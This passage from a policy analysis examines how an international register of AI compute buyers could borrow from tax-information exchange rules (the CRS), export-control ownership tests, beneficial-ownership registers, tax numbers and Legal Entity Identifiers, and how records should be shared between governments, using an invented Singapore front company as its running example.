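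The form need not delay a sale. The customer can confirm it online or in a recorded telephone call, and the seller may fill in what it already knows, except for the country of tax residence. Individuals resident in two countries must now declare both, whereas previously they could use a tax treaty to choose one. A compute register would need a similar rule for corporate groups with headquarters in more than one country.

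### Why the search stops at the front company

A bank reports an active company to the country where the company is resident and does not look for its owners. Bomare and Collin describe a Luxembourg consultancy owned by people in the United Kingdom, with an account abroad. Only Luxembourg receives the record, and the CRS does not oblige it to pass the record on to the UK. This is defensible in a tax system designed mainly to find private savings held in a company's name, because a trading company usually pays tax on its own profits. But for compute, a working business with large contracts is exactly the kind of customer whose owners governments want to identify.

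Nearly all companies that buy computing power would count as active, since an AI developer earns money from subscriptions and a reseller earns service fees. The main exception might be a company with no staff that owns a data centre and leases it to one tenant, because rents can count as passive income. The CRS would then require identifying the people who control the landlord, but not those who control the tenant using the chips.

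Several other provisions in the OECD's 2014 text also end the search, or prevent any report at all:

| Type of customer | Condition in the CRS | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Trading company | Less than half of income and less than half of assets are passive | The company, without its owners |
| New business | Has not begun operating and is investing in order to do so, for up to 24 months after its formation | The company, without its owners |
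| Holding company | Does almost nothing except hold or finance trading subsidiaries, and is not an investment fund | The company, without its owners |
| Company in liquidation or reorganisation | Has not been a financial institution in the past five years | The company, without its owners |
| Publicly traded company or its affiliate | Shares trade regularly; an affiliate shares more than 50% common ownership | No record |
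| Government body | Includes some companies that a state wholly owns | No record |

The 24-month exemption for new businesses makes sense for banks, because a start-up with its investors' money on deposit earns only interest and would otherwise count as passive. But 24 months is long enough for several training runs, and the company could then go into liquidation and still count as active. A company could therefore exist only to train one model, without any seller ever having to ask who owned it.

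Suppose the invented Singapore company from earlier, which belongs to a British Virgin Islands holding company, rents from sellers in Malaysia, Japan and Germany that apply the CRS rules for companies unchanged. It gives each seller a Singapore address and TIN and describes itself as active, which is true because it is eight months old and is spending its capital on computing power to start a business. Each seller reports its contract, and the three governments send the records to Singapore.

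Singapore can now add the contracts together and see that the company controls 15,000,000 TPP, which none of the sellers could have known. But the records name only the Singapore company, so if a person in China owns the holding company, neither that person nor China appears in them. Classifying the holding company would not have helped, because it does nothing except own a trading subsidiary and so would also count as active.

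The result is worse if a publicly traded Chinese group owns the Singapore company. Sellers do not report affiliates of publicly traded companies, so Singapore receives nothing. A contract with a fourth seller, based in Singapore, would not produce a record either, whoever owned the company, because the CRS covers only foreign customers.

The simplest fix is to drop the distinction between active and passive entities, along with the exemptions for publicly traded companies and government bodies. Every customer above the reporting threshold would then have to disclose its controlling persons. This would be a heavy burden for banks, but a compute register would cover far fewer customers.

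Under the Common Reporting Standard, a bank's search for who controls a customer ends with natural persons and passes over the companies in between. If a Chinese technology group owns a Singapore company that buys compute, the most useful fact is the group's name. But a large group may have no individual shareholder with more than 25%, and the search would then end with a senior manager, who might be a local director living in Singapore. A compute register would therefore have to record the ultimate parent as well as the controlling persons.

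### How often banks find the owner

Bomare and Collin could test the procedure because a hacker took records from the Isle of Man branch of Cayman National Bank, and a transparency group published them in 2019. The data cover about 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts between 2007 and mid-2019. The researchers identified the owners of more than 85% of the companies, partly by searching the bank's documents by hand. They then compared the accounts the bank seemed obliged to report with the reports it had prepared. They left out trusts because other changes in UK tax law affected trusts in the same years.

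The bank reported about 89% of the money that residents of CRS countries held in their own names in 2016, and 98% in 2018. For money they held through active and passive companies, the share was only 52% in 2016, 30% in 2017 and 35% in 2018.

The reporting rules explain why most of the missing company money went unreported. In 2017, as much as 48% of all company money, reported and unreported, belonged to active companies in places to which the Isle of Man sent no records. Most were Isle of Man companies, which the bank did not have to report because they were in its own jurisdiction. Over the three years, between 6% and 17% of the total was in older accounts below the USD 250,000 threshold. Another 16% to 23% went unreported for reasons the researchers could not establish. For example, the bank did not appear to report passive companies with Indian owners, although India was entitled to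 the information.

The bank was not responsible for reporting most of the wealth in the study. In 2018, 81% of it belonged to investment entities, including asset managers, trust companies and the vehicles they manage. These count as financial institutions and either report for themselves or have a manager who does. The bank reported half of the remaining 19%. The rules exempted another 32% of that remainder, and the other 18% apparently should have been reported but was not.

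The leak does not show what the investment entities reported. Tax authorities learned about roughly 90% of the wealth (the 81% plus half of the 19%) if the entities reported everything, and about 10% if they reported nothing. The success of the CRS at this bank therefore depended almost entirely on firms whose behaviour nobody outside could observe. In 2021, only 11 of the more than 9,000 institutions that reported under the CRS in the Isle of Man were banks.

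Compute reporting could have a similar problem, because under the division of work described earlier, a cloud company owned by its main customer would be reporting on its owner. Bomare and Collin recommend that banks report every account they maintain, since anti-money-laundering rules already require them to hold most of the information. Chip makers and large cloud providers could likewise report their sales to resellers. If they marked those sales as resales, officials could avoid counting the same chips twice.

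The study covers only one small bank in the first three years of the CRS, and the researchers could classify only about 62% of the companies. Local companies made up 68% of the bank's company customers, so the exemption for customers in the bank's own jurisdiction had an unusually large effect. But a compute buyer who knew about such an exemption could easily set up a company in the country where it wanted to rent.

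After an exchange agreement was announced, the bank's corporate customers with owners in the affected countries were about 10% more likely to close their accounts than other companies. Individuals reacted later and less strongly. Over time, the number of individual customers from affected countries fell compared with the rest, while the number of company owners did not, which suggests that people who used companies felt safer. A long delay between announcing a compute register and starting it would likewise give buyers time to reorganise.

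Banks often fail to report an owner even when the CRS requires one, which helps to explain the earlier figure of about 60% for passive entities in Denmark and Great Britain. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) presents such figures for 2022, collected from national tax authorities. The percentages are shares of accounts, not money, and they predate the reporting of roles.

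The gaps matter most in financial centres such as tax havens. Owners are hardest to identify when they hold wealth through passive entities, the structures that people with something to hide are most likely to use. These entities held 63% of the wealth that such centres reported to Denmark, compared with 17% of the wealth reported from elsewhere.

If compute sellers did no better than these banks, a register would be missing the owner of about two in five customers. With 300 large customers, that would be 120 cases, which a small team could investigate in a year. Officials could also require the seller to suspend a customer who refused to answer.

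### Who profits, who owns and who directs

US export controls contain two other tests for looking behind a company. Neither depends on how the company earns its money.

The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends the same restrictions to any company that is at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by organisations on the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If several of them own shares, their holdings count together. The rule also covers companies owned by organisations on some other US lists.

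The rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security first suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China, and then prolonged the suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). According to Kharon, a firm that sells data on company ownership, the US Treasury Secretary had signalled the extension in September and cited efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing. An international register could hardly rely on a test that one government can suspend during trade talks, although other governments could adopt the same method.

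The rule can count one company as blacklisted but not another in which blacklisted companies have a larger economic interest. In an example from Kharon, two blacklisted companies own 35% and 15% of Company C, which owns 50% of Company D. Company C counts as blacklisted because the two shares add up to 50%. Company D then counts too because Company C owns 50% of it, although the two companies' combined economic interest in D is only 25%. If a single blacklisted company instead owned 49% of Company C, and Company C owned all of Company D, neither C nor D would count, even though the blacklisted company's interest in D would be 49%.

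The 50% test is easy to apply, since a seller needs only a list of shareholders and simple arithmetic. But the result is only as reliable as the list, and the test does not account for control without ownership. It also extends a blacklisting to a company's subsidiaries but not to its parent.

The Affiliates Rule handles missing ownership information better than the CRS does. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that, under Red Flag 29, a supplier must obtain a licence if it knows a customer has a blacklisted owner but cannot determine the size of that owner's share. This gives the customer a reason to prove who owns it. Under the CRS, a bank in a similar position names one of the customer's senior managers instead and carries on. A compute register could require sellers to mark ownership as "not established" when they cannot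 determine it, which would prompt an inquiry.

The November 2026 rule on remote access uses the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters to address who directs a company, without needing a blacklist. Morrison Foerster notes that this location also affects how chip manufacturers must treat some designers' chips. A seller can usually find an ordinary corporate group's headquarters in its annual report, but if one individual owns the company, the ultimate parent may be a holding company headquartered at a law firm's address.

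The CRS search for controlling persons was designed to find people who owe tax, so it comes closest to showing who profits. The three tests can give different results for the same customer. The table applies them to the Singapore company under each of four possible owners of its holding company. It assumes that the Affiliates Rule is in force and that sellers search for the controlling persons of every customer.

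| Owner of the holding company | Controlling persons | 50% ownership by blacklisted companies | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publicly traded Chinese group that is not blacklisted | Probably a senior manager | Not met | China |
| One person living in China | That person | Not met | Depends on where the holding company is run |
| Two blacklisted Chinese companies with 30% and 25%, and a Singapore investor with 45% | Anyone with more than 25% through these owners, otherwise a senior manager | Met | Probably not China, since neither Chinese company has control alone |
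| A blacklisted Chinese company with 20% and the right to appoint most directors | Whoever controls the Chinese company, otherwise a senior manager | Not met, though the link is a warning sign | Probably China, if the right to appoint directors makes the Chinese company the parent |

No single test identifies the Chinese connection in all four cases. A register should therefore collect the facts each test requires: the controlling persons and their roles, the shareholders and their percentage stakes, and the ultimate parent and where it is headquartered. Each government could then apply its own test to the same record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule already requires some sellers to collect much of this information.

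A lower ownership threshold would also help. If customers had to list everyone who owns more than 10%, they would list at most nine owners. The list would include all four of the equal partners who fall outside the 25% threshold. It would also include an investor who owns 20% and has unusual powers over the board, whom a bank might otherwise find only if it asked the right question about control.

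### What ownership registers add

All three tests rely heavily on what the customer tells the seller. Many countries keep registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies. These registers could provide a second source, but they have become harder to access.

In 2018 the European Union required its members to open their company ownership registers to the general public. Its Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, ruling that unrestricted access interfered too much with owners' rights to privacy and data protection. Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, soon closed their registers to the public. Authorities kept their access, as did banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties. A 2024 directive gives access to others who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

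A compute seller does not clearly belong to any of these groups. Cloud providers and chip resellers generally have no anti-money-laundering duties, and the EU does not grant access for the purpose of finding out who is training an AI model. A German data centre may therefore have no right to look up a Luxembourg customer's owner in the register, although the customer's bank does. Governments could change this by adding large compute sellers to the list of firms with access.

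The United States went further in March 2025, when the Treasury Department exempted all companies formed in the country from reporting their owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. The act, passed in 2021, had required most small companies to report. The information was never meant to be public, but law enforcement agencies and some banks could have used it. After the exemption, only foreign companies that register to do business in the United States still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. A shell company in Delaware can now rent chips in Japan without having told the federal government who owns it, even though US export rules require foreign data centres to find out who owns their customers.

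The United Kingdom still publishes its register, which anyone can search for free. It lists people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who have significant control in some other way. But the companies themselves supply most of the information. If the owner of a shell entity gives the seller a false name, the register may contain the same name, so a match would prove very little.

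Singapore and the British Virgin Islands both collect information on companies' owners, but neither publishes it freely. The three sellers would probably learn nothing about the invented customer from those registers, but Singapore's authorities could look up the company in their own. It would therefore make sense for sellers to collect the customer's statement and for the government that receives the record to check it. The check would work best on individual owners, because beneficial-ownership registers exist mainly to name natural persons. To find the ultimate parent, officials would usually have to look in the group's published accounts.

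## Choosing the number that identifies the buyer

Singapore can add up contracts from Malaysia, Japan and Germany only if it can tell that the same company signed all three. Names are unreliable, because one seller may write "Pte Ltd" where another writes "Private Limited", and companies can change their names. Addresses are not much better, since hundreds of shell entities may share one law firm's address. When a bank's report lacks a valid TIN, the IRS has to rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which banks and taxpayers may not report consistently, according to the US Government Accountability Office, as quoted by the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group. A company has no birth date to match, and sellers may not record when it was incorporated.

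A number identifies buyers better if each company has only one and no two companies share it. It should stay the same when the company moves or changes its name. The seller must be able to check it when the buyer supplies it, and the authority that receives the record must have the same number in its own files. Taxpayer identification numbers (TINs) meet these conditions fairly well for individuals but less well for companies.

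### How a tax number works

Each country chooses its own format for TINs, and the OECD publishes the countries' descriptions of their rules on a website it last updated in May 2026. Social security numbers and business registration numbers can serve as TINs, according to HMRC's *International Exchange of Information Manual*.

Some tax number formats contain information about the holder. According to a table by the broker eToro, *Tax Identification Numbers* (2021), Albania's number for individuals has ten characters, as in I05101999Q. The first six give the person's date of birth and gender, the next three distinguish people born on the same day, and the last is a check character. A bank can compare the birth date in the number with the one on the self-certification.

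A Singapore company's TIN is the Unique Entity Number (UEN) it receives when it registers. The Singapore page of the OECD's *Information on Tax Identification Numbers* gives the format as a four-digit year, five more digits and a check letter. The invented Singapore company is eight months old, so its UEN would begin with 2026, and a seller who knew the format could tell from the number that the company was new.

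A check digit or letter is the result of a calculation on the rest of the number. The Singapore page does not give the formula for the check letter, but Norway's is well known. A Norwegian company's nine-digit registration number is also its TIN, and the last digit depends on the first eight. Suppose these are 12345678. A computer multiplies each digit by a fixed weight and adds the results:

(1 × 3) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 7) + (4 × 6) + (5 × 5) + (6 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (8 × 2) = 138

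Dividing 138 by 11 leaves a remainder of 6, and 11 − 6 = 5, so the full number is 123456785. If a clerk swaps the 5 and the 6 in the middle and types 123465785, the sum becomes 139 and the last digit should be 4, so the seller's software can reject the number while the customer is still filling in the form. This formula catches every mistake in a single digit and every swap of two different neighbouring digits.

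The check is much weaker against invented numbers. A random nine-digit number passes about one time in eleven, and anyone can calculate the right last digit and add it. Any digit repeated nine times also passes, including 000000000, 111111111 and 999999999, because the eight weights, plus 1 for the check digit itself, add up to 33, a multiple of 11.

A number that passes the check may never have been issued, or may belong to someone else. Many company numbers are public, so a dishonest customer could copy one from a respectable firm's website. Singapore has had a similar problem with the identity numbers that serve as individuals' TINs. According to the tax-number guide LookupTax, Singapore's data protection and cybersecurity agencies urged organisations in June 2025 to stop using these numbers "as passwords or to authenticate individuals". Private organisations have until the end of 2026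 to comply.

To check that the number belongs to the customer, a compute seller could look it up in the company register and compare the entry with the person who signed the contract and the bank account used to pay the invoices. The authority could also send each company a yearly list of the contracts recorded under its number. If someone else had used a company's number, the company would see the contract on its list and have good reason to complain.

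### How often banks supply the number

The first large count of missing and invalid TINs comes from FATCA, in *Despite Spending Nearly $380 Million, the Internal Revenue Service Is Still Not Prepared* (2018), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Between January 2015 and September 2017, the IRS received about 8.76 million new reports on accounts at foreign institutions. About 1.1 million had no TIN and 3.2 million had an invalid one, such as "000000000", together about half of all the reports.

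The IRS's software notified the institution if the field was blank, but not if the number was invalid. Only in 2018 did it begin to treat a single repeated digit as an error. A later audit, TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), gives the figures behind this table:

| Tax year | Reports received | No TIN | Invalid TIN | Valid TIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
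| 2016 | 6.9 million | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| 2017 | 10.1 million | 16% | 45% | 39% |
| 2018 | 8.9 million | 2% | 51% | 48% |
| 2019 | 8.3 million | 1% | 52% | 48% |

Blank fields almost disappeared, but the share of valid numbers hardly rose, so many institutions seem to have filled the field with invalid entries. The true share of valid numbers may be slightly higher than the table shows. TIGTA counted a TIN as valid only if it was in the Social Security database, which covers people, so some genuine company numbers may have counted as invalid.

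The US government had also given most institutions extra time. For 2017 to 2019, institutions in many partner countries could omit existing customers' TINs if they reported a date of birth, asked for the number every year and searched their own records for it. For 2020, the IRS introduced codes to explain a missing TIN, for example when a US birthplace was the only sign that the customer was American. TIGTA worried that the codes would make it easier for institutions to keep omitting the number.

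Invalid TINs are still a problem. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance … Nonfilers* (2026) describes an IRS campaign aimed at people with very large foreign accounts. The campaign's filters picked out 1,609 taxpayers, but staff then dropped 447 of them, more than a quarter, because of data problems such as invalid TINs. A compute register would also focus on a small number of very large customers, so dropping a quarter of them would be unacceptable.

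European results were better, though also early. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021), 70% of the individuals' accounts that EU countries reported to each other had a TIN, and 73% of the companies' accounts had a registration number. In an older EU exchange of information on income such as wages and pensions, only 2% of taxpayers in 2015 to 2017 had a TIN from the country that received the record.

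The difference probably comes from how the sender obtained the number. Banks collect foreign TINs on the self-certification, but tax authorities took the data on wages and pensions from their own national databases, where there was little reason to record foreign numbers.

The auditors also found that only one of the five countries they visited checked the quality of the banks' data, and none had fined a bank for poor reporting. Newer percentages are hard to find. The European Commission evaluated the system again in November 2025 and still wanted better data matching and stronger penalties, according to PwC's *Second evaluation of the EU Directive on Administrative Cooperation in Taxation* (2025). In June 2026, the Commission proposed a revised directive, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, lists as still under deliberation.

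A compute register should make the number compulsory, because buyers may leave out an optional one. American taxpayers with foreign assets can choose whether to enter their bank's FATCA registration number on their own form, and fewer than 3% of the 1.8 million forms that the IRS received for 2016 to 2019 contained it. The seller should check the buyer's number against the company register before giving the buyer access.

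### Companies with several numbers, or none

Companies have no worldwide tax number. A group with subsidiaries in 40 countries will usually have at least 40 TINs, and nothing in one subsidiary's number connects it to the others or to the parent. Even a single company can have more than one TIN. Singapore has a separate format for foreign companies that register there, so a German company with a Singapore branch could give its German number to one seller and its Singapore number to another. Both numbers would be genuine, but a computer matching buyers by TIN would count the company as two buyers.

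Other companies have no TIN. The British Virgin Islands issues no TINs or equivalent identifiers for tax purposes, according to the OECD's page on the territory. The law firm Harneys says that Bermuda and the Cayman Islands don't issue them to companies either. All three territories appear in the IRS's *List of jurisdictions that do not issue foreign TINs*, but so do Australia and Japan, which do issue tax numbers. The list also includes countries whose laws restrict who may collect or disclose the numbers.

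A bank that applies the CRS may leave the TIN blank if the customer's country does not issue one. Since the 2026 amendments, the Cayman Islands' official self-certification form has asked for a TIN for every country of tax residence, or an adequate reason for not having one (Walkers, *Update on Cayman Islands CRS self certifications and reporting*, 2026). A company managed from another country may be resident there and have that country's number. In 2021 the Cayman authorities found that a significant number of CRS returns had omitted the TIN or its equivalent (IHS Markit, *Cayman Islands DITC Compliance Update*, 2021).

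These gaps would be more serious for compute than for savings accounts. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, three of the largest Chinese technology groups, all have a Cayman company as their listed parent. In the invented example, the Singapore company has a TIN, but its holding company in the British Virgin Islands probably does not. If a register relied on TINs, it would have no number for the company that connects the Singapore buyer to its owner.

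The registration number that the US gives foreign banks under FATCA shows that one government can number companies worldwide. By March 2021, almost 380,000 institutions had registered. Tax authorities do not accept the number in place of a TIN, as the British Virgin Islands' tax authority explained in a December 2025 presentation, *ITA Webinar (23 Dec 25)* (2026). The number is also of little direct use for registering compute buyers, because it covers financial institutions and few AI developers would qualify.

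### The alternatives to a tax number

Governments and regulators already use several other ways to identify companies. The table compares them with the TIN and applies each to the invented company:

| Identifier | Who has one | How a seller can check it | What it shows about the parent | The Singapore company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIN | Most companies, but not those in some low-tax jurisdictions | Often by format only | Nothing | Has one, but its holding company probably does not |
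| National registration number | Almost every company | In the national company register | Usually nothing | Has one, the same as its TIN, and so does its holding company |
| Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) | About 3 million entities, mostly because of financial rules | In a free worldwide database | The direct and ultimate parents, with exceptions | Probably has none unless a seller requires it |
| EU VAT number | Businesses registered for VAT in the EU | On a free EU website | Nothing | Has none if it only rents computing power |
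| Country-by-country tax report | Groups with revenue of at least EUR 750 million | A seller cannot, because the report is confidential | The whole group | Appears only if it belongs to a large group |

**National registration numbers** have the widest coverage. The British Virgin Islands, for example, issues no TINs but gives every company a registration number. Registration numbers are also easier to use outside the tax system. The agency that runs a compute register might not be a tax authority, in which case tax secrecy laws could stop it from looking up a TIN, but anyone can cite a public registration number.

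This is especially convenient in Singapore. In 2009 the UEN became the single number for dealing with the company registry, the tax authority, customs and 48 other agencies, according to GovTech's *Singapore entities to get one identification number for all government interaction*. If the hypothetical company also imported servers, officials could find its customs declarations under the same number it gave to the cloud providers.

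The main weakness of company registration numbers is that the same number can exist in several places. Britain and Denmark both use eight digits, for example. In Germany, different courts keep separate commercial registers, so companies in Munich and Berlin can have the same number. A record would therefore have to include the country and, where necessary, the register. A company that moves its registration abroad will also get a new number.

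**EU VAT numbers** are the ones sellers already have the strongest reason to check. When a German cloud provider sells to a French business, it normally charges no German VAT, and the customer accounts for the tax in France. If the customer turns out not to be a business, the provider may owe the tax itself. Sellers therefore look up the customer's number on the EU's free website, which for some countries also returns the name and address.

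The German provider must also report the French customer's VAT number and the total value of its purchases to the German tax authority, usually every month or quarter. The French authority can then see these totals and those from sellers elsewhere in the EU. In effect, the EU already has a system that adds up what a business buys across borders. But it records the value of the purchases and not what was bought, so EUR 5 million of computing power looks the same as EUR 5 million of consulting.

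The invented company falls outside this system. It is a business outside the EU that buys a service, so the German seller charges no German VAT and has no EU VAT number to report. Malaysia and Japan are not part of the system either. VAT data could help find European buyers missing from a compute register, but they could not supply the register's main identifier.

Country-by-country tax reports come closest to showing a whole corporate group. The parent of a large multinational files one each year, listing every company in the group, where each is resident, and its TIN if it has one. The report has no separate number for the group, but the parent's TIN can serve as one. Tax authorities exchange the reports. According to PwC, even the Cayman Islands takes part in the reporting.

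If a large Chinese group owned the invented company, the group's report would probably list it. But the report is not due until a year after the financial year ends, and governments then have up to three more months to exchange it. Because the company dates from 2026, Singapore might not receive a report that lists it until March 2028. If one wealthy person owned it through the holding company, there might be no report.

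Governments have also made little use of these reports. The European Court of Auditors sampled 50 and found that tax officials had followed up only two, while 30 had led to no action. The rules limit how governments may use the reports, as the Tax Justice Network points out, so a compute agency would need new legal permission to see them. It could then use old reports to check what a customer says about its own group.

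### The Legal Entity Identifier

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for companies and other organisations. Financial regulators created it after struggling during the 2008 crisis to establish which companies owed money to which. Each code has a prefix for the organisation that issued it, a string of characters for the entity it identifies and two check digits. The format is the same everywhere, and a company keeps its code if it changes its name or address.

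Most companies have never needed a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). LEIs are most common among banks, funds and businesses that trade securities or derivatives, largely because regulators require them for those trades. Since 2018, investment firms in the EU have had to refuse most securities trades for a company without an LEI. The rules for a compute register could likewise prohibit sellers from giving a large customer access until it has an LEI.

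The cost of an LEI would hardly matter. It is typically USD 50 to 100 a year. Issuers set their own prices, and some charge twice as much as their competitors, according to LEI Register, an agent that sells the codes. By comparison, each of the invented company's three contracts costs about USD 5.5 million a year at the earlier price of USD 2 per chip-hour.

Anyone can search the LEI database for free. Each entry contains the company's legal name, its addresses, the register where it was incorporated and its number there, so a seller can compare that number with the one on the customer's form. The company has to renew its entry every year, or the database marks the code as lapsed. Many codes have lapsed, so the seller should check the status as well as the name.

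The entry should also name the customer's direct and ultimate parents, which the system defines as the companies that include the customer in their consolidated accounts. This definition works well for ordinary groups, where auditors have already decided which companies belong together. If a publicly traded Chinese group owned the invented company and consolidated it in the group's accounts, the database should name the group as the ultimate parent.

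However, the rules let a company leave out its parent if no parent prepares consolidated accounts, for example because an individual owns the company directly. The company may also decline if a law prevents it from naming the parent, the parent does not consent, or publication could harm either of them. A private holding company in the British Virgin Islands might not prepare consolidated accounts, so the invented company could have a valid LEI and still name no parent.

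These exceptions make sense in a public database, but a compute register would not have to accept them. The seller could require the customer to name its parent in confidence and give the parent's LEI. If the customer refused, the seller would mark the ownership as "not established".

### Two numbers for each company

A compute register should require the buyer's national registration number, the country and register it comes from, and the LEI. The registration number connects the record to files that the home government already has, and even a new shell entity will have one on its first day. The LEI gives sellers in every country the same code for the same buyer, even if the company uses its head office's registration number in one place and its branch's in another. Requiring both numbers also helps catch errors, because a clerk who mistypes one is unlikely to mistype the other so that it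 matches the same wrong company.

TINs would play a smaller role. Tax authorities might want them as an extra field, and they would help identify a company's controlling persons, since LEIs are for organisations and most owners will not have one. For an individual, a TIN with a date of birth is probably the best available combination.

The register would need the same pair of numbers for the parent and any holding company in between. In the invented case, each seller would report the Singapore company's UEN and LEI, and the registration number and LEI of the British Virgin Islands holding company. If a Chinese group were at the top, each seller would report the group's numbers too. The buyer could still sign the three contracts through three different Singapore companies, each with its own genuine numbers. Only the numbers of the holding company or its owner would then connect the contracts.

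## Sending the record to the country that needs it

Once the sellers have the right numbers, Malaysia, Japan and Germany each hold a record of the same Singapore company. Nobody can add up the contracts until the records are in one place. Under the CRS, all three countries would send their records to Singapore, through a system of laws, agreements and software that governments spent years building. A compute register could copy most of that system, but it would probably have to send the records somewhere else.

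### How a record crosses a border

A bank in Kuala Lumpur reports to the Malaysian tax authority because Malaysian law requires it, and every other participating country has had to pass a similar law. The Global Forum, the international body that monitors tax exchange, has made 966 recommendations on these laws, and governments have carried out 735 of them, according to the OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025). The largest group of outstanding recommendations concerns institutions and accounts that countries have exempted in breach of the standard. Compute reporting would be open to the same abuse, since a government could exempt a state laboratory or a favoured cloud company.

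Tax secrecy laws normally stop an authority from sending these reports abroad, so countries also need a treaty that permits it. Nearly all of them use the *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), which the Council of Europe and the OECD drew up together. Article 6 commits the parties to exchange information automatically, but only for the categories of cases and under the procedures they set in a further agreement. The convention entered into force in 1995, so it had permitted bulk exchange for about 22 years when countries sent the first CRS records in 2017.

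The further agreement is between "competent authorities", the offices that each country names to deal with its partners. The 116 jurisdictions that exchange under the CRS form 6,670 possible pairs, too many to negotiate separately, so each country signs one multilateral text and lists the partners it will exchange with. Exchange between two countries begins when each has listed the other. *A Call to Action* (Casi, Nenadic and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 2,600 bilateral relationships by December 2017. Countries have promised to exchange with every interested country that meets the confidentiality standards, so they cannot choose their partners freely. Some jurisdictions without an income tax send records but do not receive any.

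The agreement also fixes the format, XML, a type of text file that labels each item. A computer in Madrid can then distinguish a TIN from an account number, whichever country sent the file. A new version of the format comes into use in 2027. The OECD has also published a standard error message, which KPMG's client alert *OECD* (2025) describes as a structured way for authorities to tell each other about mistakes in the data. A compute version would need new fields for chips, TPP, chip-hours and the parent company's numbers. The software would be fairly simple, but governments would first have to agree on definitions, such as whether reserved but unused chips count towards a customer's total.

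Each authority encrypts its files and sends them through the Common Transmission System. The Global Forum manages this system, which only carries files between countries, so no central database contains all the accounts. The OECD's model agreement gives authorities nine months from the end of the calendar year to send their records. That is much too slow for compute. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for a training run from January to March 2026, the record could arrive as late as 30 September 2027, 18 months after the run ended. If reports were quarterly and due within 30 days, the record would arrive by the end of April 2026.

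Before a country receives any data, experts assess whether its laws and computer systems will keep the data safe, and they continue to assess it afterwards. If they find a serious weakness, the country must fix it before it can start or continue receiving records. Meanwhile, it can still send records to other countries.

### When a country fails

The 2025 peer review rated the legal frameworks of four jurisdictions "Not In Place". Jordan and Montenegro had no domestic law. Kazakhstan and the Maldives had laws with significant gaps, although the Maldives still sent records to 78 partners that year. Trinidad and Tobago had a law but had still not exchanged any records seven years after its agreed starting date.

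The review also rated 21 jurisdictions, including Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago, "Non-Compliant" in practice. Most of them send their files every year, but when the Global Forum reviewed them they lacked a complete system for checking that banks report correctly. Their partners may receive files that arrive on time but omit some accounts. Most of these ratings date from 2022 and may be out of date. Good ratings can be out of date too. Lebanon is rated "On Track", but the OECD's table of exchanges lists it as delayed in every year since 2022.

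Curaçao, another of the 21, sent records to 78 partners in 2024 and none in 2025, because it had suspended its exchanges while it reviewed its confidentiality safeguards. Russia sent records to 69 partners in 2021, and the OECD has no data for Russia since then.

A country dissatisfied with a partner can suspend the exchange in writing with immediate effect. The model agreement's grounds for suspension include poor confidentiality, late or inadequate records, and exemptions that defeat the purpose of the standard. Ending the agreement takes 12 months. Suspension penalises a country like Spain, which wants the data to collect tax, but hardly penalises a tax haven that has no income tax and receives no records. Parrinello cites research that found no response to the CRS in tax havens with weak enforcement. A country that earns money by hosting data centres might likewise have no use for foreign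 compute records, so the threat of withholding them would not persuade it to supervise its own sellers.

### Where a compute record should go

The CRS sends a record to the country where the account holder is resident because that country is entitled to the tax. This rule would have some advantages for compute. Singapore can demand documents from the invented company, question its directors and look up its owners. If sellers also reported the controlling persons and the ultimate parent, copies would also go to their countries of residence.

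But other governments may have a stronger interest in the purchase than Singapore does. The United States might want to know where American chips have gone, and Germany might want to know whether the customer renting 316 chips in Frankfurt has twice as many elsewhere. Under the CRS rule, Germany would send its own record to Singapore and learn nothing about the contracts in Malaysia and Japan. Under the convention, Singapore could pass on the records from Malaysia and Japan only with those countries' consent.

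The rule fails if the buyer's own government is the hidden customer. Suppose a defence ministry sets up a private company at home and has it rent chips in three countries. All three sellers report correctly, and their governments send the records to the ministry's government. That government learns which contracts foreign authorities have noticed and can move the next one to a country that does not report. None of the other governments learns how much the company has rented in total. The tax system rarely faces this problem, because a government has little reason to help its residents evade its own taxes.

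Governments could send every record to every participant. Each participant could then add up any buyer's contracts, so no single government could hide the total. But a leak from any one of them could expose every record. If each of 30 governments had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With 100 governments it would be about 63%. These percentages are illustrative, but tax authorities do lose data. In 2019 a hacker stole records on about five million people from Bulgaria's revenue agency.

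Companies would also object to sending a copy of every record to every country. A French developer that rents 20,000 chips in Japan may not want anyone to know that it is about to train a much larger model. Many governments want to promote a domestic AI company, and some own shares in one, so the developer could reasonably fear that a competitor would learn of its order.

A third design is a central index. Each government would keep the full records from its own sellers and send the index a short entry for each contract, with the numbers of the buyer and its parents, the TPP and the dates. The entry would leave out prices, contract terms and the addresses of data centres. Software would add up the entries for each buyer and alert the governments concerned when the total passed a threshold. With a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, the index would alert Malaysia, Japan and Germany as soon as the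 three entries totalled 15,000,000. These are the countries whose authorities can order the sellers to suspend the customer. Singapore would normally receive the alert too, unless one of the other three had grounds to suspect Singapore's government of being involved.

For buyers below the threshold, a government could ask the index about a named company and learn only which countries had records of it. It would then have to ask those countries for the details and explain why it wanted them. The automatic totals are essential because, with queries alone, a government would need to suspect a company before it could learn anything, which is the old weakness of exchange on request. The index should also log every query, since a government could otherwise use it to check how visible its own front companies were.

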